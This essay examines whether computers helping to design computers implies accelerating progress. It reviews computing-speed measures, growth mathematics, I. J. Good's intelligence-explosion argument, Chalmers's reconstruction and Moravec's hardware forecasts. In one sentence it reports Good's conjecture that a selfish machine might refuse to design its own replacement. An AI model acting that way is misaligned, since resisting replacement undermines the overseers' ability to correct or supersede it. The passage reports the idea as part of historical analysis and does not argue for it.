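# Computers designing computers as an argument for accelerating progress: Good, Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and the measured record

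## How computing progress is measured and what counts as acceleration

Computers help design computers, so each better generation of machines makes the next one easier to design, and progress in computing should speed up.

Writers have defended versions of this argument since 1959. The British statistician I. J. Good reasoned about a future machine that could design machines better than people can. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tied the idea to the growth of computing power. Moravec and Kurzweil also pointed to a feedback already at work in computer-aided design (CAD), the software that carries out or checks steps in designing a chip or computer. Judging these arguments takes some knowledge of what that software does and how people measure computers.

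### Computers in the design of computers

One or two engineers with slide rules could design an early integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon carrying many electronic components. Operators cut the layout by hand into plastic film, and a camera reduced the pattern to make the mask for printing the chip. The Computer History Museum's *Designing Integrated Circuits* has photographs of them at work. By 1966, IBM engineers could enter a circuit on a graphical display, check it for errors and convert it automatically into mask patterns, according to the museum's *1966*.

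*Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) describes how Intel moved chip design from paper to software. In the 1970s its engineers did most design work with pencil and paper. They could simulate a circuit, or predict its behaviour before it was made, only up to a few hundred transistors, the switches that make up a chip. For the 386 processor of 1985, Intel adopted logic synthesis, in which a program turns a description of what a circuit must do into a network of logic gates. Other programs handled placement (where each gate sits) and routing (which way the wires run). On the 486, one chain of programs went from written description to finished layout. Checking became the largest computing load, and simulated tests of whole designs came to use more than 80 percent of the computing resources.

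People still chose the architecture and wrote the description that the synthesis program used. They also laid out the 486's datapaths, the regular blocks that do arithmetic, by hand because the result was denser and faster.

The loop in the argument was literal at Intel, where the teams wanted to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines. Transistor counts quadrupled from one major processor to the next, and Intel could not hire engineers at that pace. Gelsinger and colleagues credit software with letting the designers keep up, which is a weaker claim than acceleration. The 386, 486 and Pentium came out four years apart, in 1985, 1989 and 1993.

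### Four measures of the same machines

The most famous measure of progress is the transistor count. Gordon Moore proposed it when he was research director at Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled roughly every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years. He also hoped that design automation might lead from logic diagram to working circuit "without any special engineering". In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time, and Moore's law now means the revised version, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's *Press Kit* describes it as an observation that became a target for the industry. The law concerns how many transistors fit on a chip at low cost, not how fast the chip computes.

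Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, rose along with transistor counts for decades, then stalled because of heat. Under Dennard scaling, a chip's power consumption depended on its area and hardly at all on its number of transistors, so makers could double the transistors without using more power. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of that relationship to around 2004. *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors, records a 16,000-fold rise in transistor counts over the 25 years after the 386, while clock speeds stagnated from about 2000. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to add cores, which are separate processors on one chip. Transistor counts therefore kept growing exponentially long after clock speeds stalled, as Rupp shows in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*. Whether progress appeared to be continuing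 in 2010 depended on whether a forecaster looked at transistor counts or clock speed.

"Operations per second" is also ambiguous, because extra cores help only when the work can be split among them. Coyle and Hampton used the SPEC benchmarks, standard suites of real programs that measure both how long one task takes and throughput, the number of tasks finished in a given time. By their figures, integer throughput per dollar of processor doubled about every 1.2 years between 2000 and 2005, while single-task speed per dollar took 2.7 years to double.

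Moravec and Kurzweil's long cost curves plot price-performance, the computing speed that a unit of money buys after correction for inflation. It can rise steeply while the typical machine barely improves. The economist William Nordhaus collected data on 253 computing devices, and his *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares the median machine of each period. From the 1970s to the 1980s, the median machine's computing speed doubled about every nine years and its clock speed about every 17, while its fast memory fell by half. Yet price-performance doubled every 2.4 years, presumably because small, cheap computers had entered the sample.

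Percentage growth rates can mislead because some are logarithmic. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so a quantity that doubles every year has a growth rate of 69.3 percent rather than 100. Coyle and Hampton use base 10, so the 25 percent annual decline their table gives for the cost of integer throughput means that the cost fell by 44 percent a year. Doubling times avoid this confusion. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate for natural logarithms, and 0.301 divided by the rate for base 10.

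### A calculator of 1900 against a modern chip

Long series have to put machines that did different jobs on one scale. Nordhaus set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one: someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 has one unit of computing power. For mechanical calculators there were trials such as one that the Burroughs company published in 1909, in which a clerk with an adding machine got through a column of figures in a sixth of the time it took by hand. Many early machines could not multiply, so Nordhaus treated multiplication as repeated addition. One of his bridges to the electronic era is a formula of Moravec's:

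power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length/2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The numerator uses word length, the number of binary digits the machine processes at once, in estimating how much information one instruction handles. The denominator is the average time per instruction, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For recent machines, Nordhaus switched to benchmarks and linked each measure to the one before.

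Large errors could accumulate in a chain of measures that spans a factor of a trillion. As a check, Nordhaus had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Moravec's formula then put the machine at 4.7 × 10¹¹ times manual speed, close to the 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the chained index. The series is less reliable for early machines, where estimates differ by as much as a factor of three, and Nordhaus warns of large errors before 1945. Agreement between series is also weaker evidence when they share data. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) compared four series and found that two relied on data Moravec had gathered.

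The measured rate of progress also depends on the unit. Writers use MIPS (millions of instructions per second), cps (calculations per second) and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored with a movable decimal point), which are only roughly comparable. AI Impacts cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that used one dataset for both MIPS and FLOP/s and found that processing power per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years in MIPS and every 7.7 years in FLOP/s.

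Measures of computing cost also have to correct for inflation, since a dollar bought far more in 1900 than it does now, and the choice of correction affects the result. In Nordhaus's data, computation became 7 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006 relative to general prices, and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. Over 156 years, that tenfold gap comes to about 1.5 percent a year, which is small compared with the rapid gains after 1945 but large compared with the gains of around 3 percent a year that Nordhaus finds before the 1940s.

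Number precision makes speeds harder to compare in recent decades than in earlier ones, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, finds that AI chips average about 11 times their ordinary 32-bit speed when they use 16-bit numbers and circuits specialised for AI. With 8-bit integers they average 13 times that speed, and Nvidia's H100 chip reaches 59 times. On a single 16-bit format, Epoch AI finds that speed grows 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate, an elevenfold gain would take nearly eight years. A chart that switches formats partway through will show a burst of acceleration caused by the switch.

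Peak speed is what a machine would reach if all its arithmetic circuits did useful work on every cycle. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, led the June 2026 TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest machines. TOP500 (2026) lists its peak speed as 2,736 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) and its measured speed as 2,198 petaflop/s on the standard test, which solves a large dense system of linear equations. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) reports 22 petaflop/s on another benchmark, whose sparse equations keep the processors waiting for memory. TOP500 also lists 7,920 petaflop/s on a test that permits lower precision. All four figures are correct, and the largest is 360 times the smallest.

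Software improvements can also look like hardware progress. *CPU DB* reports that scores on one program in the SPEC suite rose 18-fold on an unchanged Intel design because compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, got better at optimising a single loop.

### Shapes of growth

Exponential growth is growth with a constant doubling time. If x is computing speed and g its growth rate, then

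dx/dt = g·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(gt)

and a doubling time of ln 2/g. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies by the same factor, the curve is a straight line. People often say "exponential" when they mean "very fast", and here that causes real confusion. The yearly gains of an exponential keep getting larger in absolute terms, but the percentage gain stays the same. Someone who argues that progress itself speeds up, in the sense of ever shorter doubling times, needs more than that.

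Faster-than-exponential growth is any growth whose doubling time keeps getting shorter, so that the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward. In double exponential growth the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as g₀·e^(ct), and the solution is

x(t) = x₀·exp[(g₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)].

The numbers become enormous but stay finite at every date. A finite-time singularity is a point at which the solution of an equation becomes infinite at a definite date. One arises when the growth rate rises in proportion to x:

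dx/dt = k·x², which gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − k·x₀·t).

At t = 1/(k·x₀) the denominator reaches zero.

Suppose all three curves start at 1 with a growth rate of 0.1 a year. After ten years the exponential reaches 2.7, and a double exponential whose growth rate doubles every decade reaches 4.2. The third curve reaches 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 years and infinity after ten. No physical computer can have infinite performance, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Vinge's "technological singularity" refers to the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and it need not involve a mathematical infinity.

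A smaller example is closer to real data. One technology doubles every two years for twelve years. Another doubles every four years for the first four years, every two years for the next four, and every year for the last four.

| Year | Constant two-year doubling | Doubling time of four, then two, then one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 | 64 | 128 |

The accelerating technology trails for most of the period, draws level at 32 in year ten, and finishes with twice the total gain. Somebody who knew only its first and last values could not tell it from a plain exponential with a doubling time of 1.7 years. Detecting acceleration takes growth rates from several periods, all on one consistent measure. (If each single doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a finite time, but a doubling time that halves every four years keeps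 every total finite.)

### Three questions to keep apart

The argument raises three questions, and answering one settles very little about the others. The first is whether accelerating progress follows from computers designing computers. The second is whether growth accelerated. The third is whether design feedback, in which better computers speed up the design of the next ones, caused any acceleration.

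The fact that computers help design better computers does not by itself show that progress will accelerate. Better computers can make design quicker while the next design gets harder, and if the two effects cancel, the doubling time stays the same. It keeps shrinking only if the help from computers grows faster than the difficulty of design. Even exponential growth with a constant doubling time involves feedback, since in dx/dt = g·x the growth rate dx/dt is proportional to the current level x.

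Whether growth accelerated is a matter for data, and the answer can change with the measure and the years.

The cause of any acceleration is the hardest thing to establish. If doubling times did shorten over some decades, design software or increased spending could each explain it. Under spending feedback, cheaper computing attracts more money, which pays for more progress in computing, and this could bend the curve upward too. Design feedback can also occur without bending the curve, as may have happened at Intel, where the tools kept design from falling behind. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence of how long design took and how much it cost, with and without the software, which a curve of computing per dollar doesn't provide.

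## I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines, 1959 to 1965

I. J. Good reasoned about a machine that nobody had built, so his version of the argument does not depend on any trend in computing per dollar. He developed it over more than a decade. Reviewing a textbook on calculating machines in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, Good (1951) guessed that a machine would go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming. He did not yet describe what would happen after that.

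### The IBM lecture

In December 1958 Good lectured at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on perceptrons, networks of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes without precise programming. The printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is almost entirely about nerve cells and how closely engineers should copy them. On the last page, Good argues that once people have a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", they can set it to designing a better one, and then an "explosion" will "clearly occur". He predicts that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and that nobody will need to work.

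He does not define "good enough" or explain why the second machine should be able to design a third. He also claims that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favours work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thinks would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

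If there is a critical size, progress below it is a poor guide to progress above it. Machines too small to be useful designers contribute little to their successors, so decades of steady hardware improvement would neither confirm nor refute Good's explosion.

Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone managed to build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Counted from the lecture, that means about 1972 to 1988. He saw the number of neurons in the human cortex as a reason for doubt. He was encouraged that electronic units might work a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that intelligent selection should waste less effort than blind evolution. These reasons all concern how soon people could build the first machine, and he gave none for how quickly machines would improve after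 that.

### From a lizard to a baby Newton

Good described the route in "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence," a 1962 essay for *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of half-developed ideas that he helped to edit. He pointed out that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.

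"Latent" is important here. A lizard cannot play draughts, but Good attributed this to its small brain and reasoned that a larger machine on the same plan ought to do better. He thought builders could probably reach the level of a baby by spending many times as much, and that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would take them to "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design something bigger and "far more economical". Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, and defined "explosive" in a note as far faster than any previous development in any science.

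People design the machines and pay for their extra size at every step up to the baby Newton. The machine's own ability matters only at the last step. The earlier steps use evolutionary time to measure difficulty, which is a loose guide to what engineers will find hard. By 1965 Good had changed his view of where the difficulty lay, and he thought most of the struggle would be in building a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

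Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. That was 20 years after the IBM lecture, where 20 years had been his central figure. He also expected a very high cost because of the number of parts involved. The human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that carry signals into the cell, which makes about 10¹² branches. But future electronic components would run some million times as fast as a neuron, so he allowed that he might have overestimated. If one fast component could do the work of a million slow ones in turn, a million components would be enough, and a range that wide gives little basis for predicting a date.

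Good acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines might then be merely "fantastically useful" for jobs such as information retrieval, and able to translate and to write music and poetry at great speed but without much inspiration. In that case, the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women. He thought it more likely than not that there was no ceiling.

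Good's notes raise a stronger doubt than any in the main text, that a brain above a certain size might face insuperable problems of organisation, just as a business or a country can grow too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent. Good preferred other explanations, for example that a bigger head would make people top-heavy. He also passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on small artificial networks could be very misleading about large ones. Both doubts threaten his proposed route from a lizard's intelligence to Newton's, because it relies on increasing size.

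An editor of the anthology added a bracketed comment at the end of the essay, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very able artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection doesn't depend on that example. Designing better machines could itself be one of the intractable problems.

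### Computers already at work in design

Good wrote in the 1962 essay that better computers, and better programming techniques even more, were greatly accelerating work on artificial intelligence. Programmers could now change a program in minutes rather than weeks, and he expected the work to grow exponentially for about eight years. He was describing people writing programs with existing tools, not computers designing computers. He did not use this observation to support the explosion, which begins only when somebody teaches a future machine how it is made.

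Good (1965) gave the fullest version of the argument three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he would not guess what principles they would use. The paper does not mention computers that already helped to design computers. In the closest passage, Good predicted that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines working in very close, "symbiotic" partnership would perhaps perform the best intellectual feats. His examples were a mathematician, who might use a computer as "rough paper", as M. H. A. Newman had suggested to Good in 1946, and a chess player, who could already do so quite effectively.

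Good expected the feats of such partnerships, by about 1980, to encourage large grants for further development. This feedback depends on funders, so it is closer to spending feedback than to design feedback. He also forecast that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by then, but he did not say that computers would help bring this about. His argument is therefore not evidence that design feedback was at work in the 1960s, since it does not draw on design software of the kind that IBM's engineers were using by 1966.

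### The 1965 argument, premise by premise

Most of the 1965 paper presents a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings. The explosion takes up one paragraph near the start, which Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*, and a sentence in the conclusions. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is a machine that can far surpass any human being in every intellectual activity.
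2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not within the twentieth century.
5. There will therefore be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence will be left far behind.

Good supported the fourth step with an argument about cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to produce a human brain by having a child. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but argued that if people could build it at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron, and doubted that anybody would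 put up more than about £100 million. He thought even that might be hard to raise without first building the machine.

The third step follows from the first two. Part of the conclusion also follows, because a machine that far surpasses everybody has already left human intelligence behind, even if it never designs anything. But the argument has a gap in its support for the further claim that there would be an explosion.

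Suppose people have built the first ultraintelligent machine. If it is a better designer than they are, it can presumably design something better than itself, since people were able to design it. The second machine then has a harder task, because it has to improve on a better design. The third step of Good's argument compares machines with people, so it gives no reason to think that the second machine's extra ability will be enough. Good needed another premise, that each machine's added ability is enough to make the next improvement. He didn't state it in the paper, and wrote instead that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

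A small calculation shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose each machine is 10 percent better than the one before and does design work 10 percent faster. The time each new design takes is the work it needs divided by the speed of the machine designing it.

| Extra work needed in each generation | Change in design time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Falls 4.5 percent each time | On paper, infinitely many generations within 22 times the first design time |
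| 10 percent | None | Exponential growth |
| 20 percent | Rises 9 percent each time | Growth goes on, but ever more slowly |

Steps 1 to 4 can be true in every row. The middle row might still count as an "explosion", since at one generation a week the machines would double in ability about every seven weeks. Good's definition requires only that progress be far faster than anything science has seen, so a constant doubling time would qualify if it were short enough. To show that it would be short enough, Good needed a claim about how long a design takes, and he made none.

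Good's paper gives one estimate of what good design is worth. He suggested that builders could trade money and complexity for ingenuity. A well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might be educated to ultraintelligence, and a much less carefully designed machine of 10¹³ components might do equally well. On those figures, skilled design can replace 9,999 of every 10,000 components. That reduction would be enormous, but it can be made only once, and Good did not estimate how much improvement would be left for the next machine to find.

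Good also warned that without advances in theory, setting the parameters of an artificial brain might take a prohibitive amount of experimentation. He was writing about human designers, but a machine designer would also have to wait for its experiments. If those take a fixed time, thinking faster would shorten only the rest of the work.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply what was missing. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long (within centuries); if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (within decades); and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after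 that.

All three include the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents an explosion.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible. Copying a brain in software isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. Good's route from the lizard to Newton assumes that enlarging a brain-like machine is too.

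Good's explosion is the third premise of Chalmers's argument, and Chalmers defends it by induction. If each machine, starting with the first AI+, can create a significantly more intelligent one, and the steps add up, the series reaches AI++. Each step relies on a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regards this thesis, which Good left out, as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

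Chalmers also gives a version that does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It uses any measurable ability G, such as programming skill, and defines G′ as the highest level of G that a system can give to something it creates. The explosion requires that G′ exceeds G at the start, and that G′ then grows by at least the same ratio as G. If people have a skill of 100 and can create a machine with 110, that machine must be able to create one with at least 121, and so on.

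The thesis only has to hold until AI++ is reached. If that takes a hundredfold increase in G, 49 steps of 10 percent are enough. This improves on Good's "unquestionably", because pointing out that nothing grows without limit is no longer enough to refute the argument.

An intelligence explosion can still fail early, even if every machine designs a better one, because the gains may diminish. Chalmers considers a case in which a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then one of 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than its maker and the series never ends, but the gains multiply to a total improvement of only about 21 percent. Critics still challenge the assumption of accelerating growth, for example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

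Chalmers uses "structural obstacles" for ways in which an ability might fail to amplify itself, and he thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious. Another is that intelligence may have an upper limit near the human level, though he thinks that would be a surprising place for evolution to have stopped. The third is that people may not be quite able enough to start the process. He points to Alan Turing as evidence against diminishing returns. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, he says, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example shows that a small difference in ability can matter a great deal for a single problem, but the proportionality thesis also depends on how much harder the problems become as designs improve, which the example doesn't show.

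There are two other kinds of obstacle. Machines might get better at design without getting better at the things people care about, such as science. Good's definition avoids this by requiring an ultraintelligent machine to be better at everything, but that makes the machine harder to build. The abilities might also exist but go unused because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, active prevention or a lack of will. Chalmers expects that motivation is the most likely thing to block an explosion, if anything does. Good had already considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger.

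Even the repaired argument establishes little about speed, because the proportionality thesis covers what a system can create but not how long that takes. To support "soon after", Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. This supports a quick start, but whether later steps stay quick again depends on how the work grows from one step to the next.

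### The forecast for 1978

In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good repeated the suggestion of an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades", a looser date than 1978, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

No machine like the one Good described existed in 1978. None had been built by the end of 2000 either, so his longer forecast, which he made in 1965 and rated only as more probable than not, also failed.

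By 1978 nobody had built a machine that was a better designer than people, so Good's claim that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion remained untested. The missed date neither refutes the claim nor supports it. It also does not show that machine intelligence has a ceiling, since a project can be late for many reasons besides being impossible.

The failure does count against the reasoning behind the date. Good had counted neurons, allowed for faster components and supposed that a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence was within reach. In 2010 Chalmers judged that the biggest bottleneck in artificial intelligence had been software rather than hardware. If so, counting neurons was never likely to give the right year. Good never spelled out part of his argument, and readers who accepted the explosion because a distinguished statistician found it obvious had less reason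 to do so after his estimate of the first step proved badly wrong.

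## Hans Moravec's rising curve and automated design, 1976 to 1998

Good counted neurons and guessed a date. Hans Moravec also counted neurons, but he combined the count with a record of what electronic parts had cost since 1950, so his dates depend on a trend that other people can check. In the mid-1970s he was at Stanford, trying to get a computer to steer a vehicle past obstacles using a television camera. The program took several minutes to process each picture, and he came to believe that computers in artificial intelligence laboratories were about a million times too slow. He argued this in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) and, for a wider audience, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), first written in July 1976.

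### A feedback in software

Moravec made his feedback claim in a passage he headed "Harangue". He compared artificial intelligence with flight, where building an aeroplane around a weak engine is heartbreakingly difficult but with enough power "a shingle will fly". He argued that researchers with slow computers had to look for clever shortcuts that might not exist. Faster computers would let them try rival schemes and compare the results. They could also run compilers too demanding for the machines of the day, which would produce efficient code with less human labour. Programs such as MIT's Mathlab, which did symbolic algebra and calculus, could take on more and speed up theoretical work. These gains would then improve the systems that had produced them, which he described as "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

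This loop doesn't depend on reaching Good's critical size, since any increase in computing power strengthens it. But Moravec was predicting what more power would do and had no measurements of a speedup. The loop he described also mostly improves software. A better compiler makes programs run faster on an existing machine but does little by itself to lower the price of the next one.

Moravec gave a rough account of why design gets harder, which Good had left out. He argued that finding the best arrangement of parts usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. A design with 30 two-way choices has about a billion versions. A computer a thousand times faster hardly helps, because it can handle only ten more choices in the same time. Designing in stages is much quicker. Three subassemblies of ten choices each have 1,024 versions apiece, so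 the designer examines 3,072 versions and then does some planning to fit the pieces together. With this method, a faster computer can handle many more subassemblies. However, Moravec assumed that the planning also grows exponentially, and he expected the result to use more parts than the best possible design. How much a faster computer speeds up design therefore depends on how well the work can be split into subassemblies.

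John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, was unconvinced. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. Moravec had asserted that people already knew brute-force solutions to most problems in artificial intelligence, which McCarthy called "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, the faster KL-10 computer could fully process a picture in 32,000 seconds, so McCarthy proposed that anyone with a brute-force solution to vision should be able to demonstrate it in about nine hours. He granted that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might include a millionfold increase in power. His objection still weakens the feedback argument, because faster machines can't run a solution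 that nobody has found.

### A thousandfold in ten years

Moravec's cost forecast did not depend on this feedback. He plotted the price of a transistor from $100 around 1950 to a twentieth of a cent in 1976. Allowing for gains in speed and reliability, he estimated that the price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold every five years, so price-performance doubled every 18 months. Prices had occasionally fallen faster when parts became cheap enough to open a mass market, as had happened with transistor radios in the early 1960s and was happening with pocket calculators in 1976. Moravec expected a bigger drop as microprocessors went into washing machines, televisions and cars. He forecast that computing would become 100 times cheaper in the next five years and another ten times cheaper in the five after that.

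The doubling time would shrink to nine months and then return to 18. This burst would come from spending feedback, since the new buyers pay for the gains.

To turn the price into a date for human-equivalent hardware, Moravec estimated that the brain's 40 billion neurons could each switch a thousand times a second. He put that at roughly a million times the power of a KA-10, the model of the PDP-10 computer that most laboratories in the field used. A second estimate, based on the speed of human vision, gave about the same figure. In 1976, $1,000 would buy a small processor and some memory that he rated a little below a KA-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. A thousandfold fall in price would reduce that to a million dollars in 1986, or a couple of years later counting from the revised essay.

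*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the later prices. One MIPS, about the speed of the old PDP-10s, cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 in a workstation by the middle of the decade and $1,000 in a cheap personal computer in 1990. At the 1990 price, a million MIPS would still have cost a billion dollars. Moravec's forecast had implied a price of about a dollar per machine by 1986, but workstations then cost about 10,000 times that.

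Moravec was right about the underlying trend, since on these prices computing became a hundred times cheaper between the early 1980s and 1990, at least as fast as his normal rate of tenfold every five years. The extra burst he expected didn't come, which accounts for a factor of ten in his error. Most of the error was in the starting price. His $1,000 machine was a 16-bit processor with memory, at a bulk discount, and he treated it as nearly equal to a computer that filled a room. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that laboratories in the 1970s were using million-dollar machines. At the normal rate, a machine that cost a million dollars in 1976 would have cost $10,000 in 1986, which was the price of a workstation.

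(In the same recollection Moravec described a first version of the forecast, from 1974, that called for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme and a few billion dollars. By 1976 he had brought the price down to a million.)

### Automated design enters the argument

By late 1978 Moravec was more cautious about cost and discussed automated design more explicitly. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) he predicted that computing would become 10,000 times cheaper in 20 years, and that a human-equivalent computer would be available for $10 million by the twenty-first century. He observed that computers had helped to design most new computers and every new integrated circuit, and he expected the design programs to get better as computers got smarter.

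Here Moravec describes design feedback as already happening. But a 10,000-fold fall in 20 years is still tenfold every five years, the same rate as before, so he did not use automated design to predict faster progress.

Moravec used it to argue for special-purpose hardware. A general-purpose computer gives up much of its power to be programmable, and he estimated that its raw circuitry had about 1,000 times the power of the finished machine. Engineers rarely tried to recover this power because wiring up a complicated function could take months, while writing a program took days. Better design software would make it practical. Moravec thought that this and the general fall in costs would bring the price of a human-equivalent machine down to a year's salary within 20 years. He didn't show the calculation, but $10 million divided by 1,000 is $10,000, about what an American worker earned in 1978.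 A gain like that lowers the whole cost curve without changing its slope.

Moravec wrote that progress would accelerate only once machines could match people, when multitudes of them would go to work as programmers and engineers, improving their own software and hardware. This argument is close to Good's and has the same gap, since Moravec did not say how fast the work would get harder.

### The date moves to 2030

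In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated a billion computations a second for the retina and ten trillion for the whole brain, figures he repeats in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec). The whole-brain figure was ten times the trillion operations a second that he remembers estimating in the 1970s.

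According to *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025), Moravec expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second by 2010, and machines costing about $1,000 to do so in 2030. He priced the supercomputer at $10 million. This is again a 10,000-fold fall in price over 20 years, so the slope of his curve had not changed in a decade. At that slope, the larger brain estimate adds five years to the date. Moravec's own 2004 account differs slightly, with a $10,000 computer "by about 2020 or 2030".

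McCarthy read the manuscript for Harvard University Press. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He thought the material was well known and objected more to wishful thinking about tiny computers of the future.

### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

The 1998 paper contains the fullest version of the brain estimate. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one reports whether there is an edge or a movement in its patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs take about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so

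1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec then took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

In 1988 Moravec had scaled up from the retina to the brain by the number of neurons, and switching to volume raised his estimate tenfold. The volume ratio is imprecise. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a retina of a full square centimetre would make the brain only 30,000 times as large.

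The estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. It comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec says is probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. For chess alone, then, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported the estimate. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If his brain estimate had been ten times larger, an efficiency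 of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Anders Sandberg criticised the estimate in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson opened. Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, so one may be a poor guide to the other. He preferred to compare neuron counts, and the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be too small, though a smaller ratio would make it too large. By another method, he estimated 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. For this he assumed 100 million columns of cortical cells with 10¹⁴ links between them, each link carrying 100 signals a second, and one instruction per signal.

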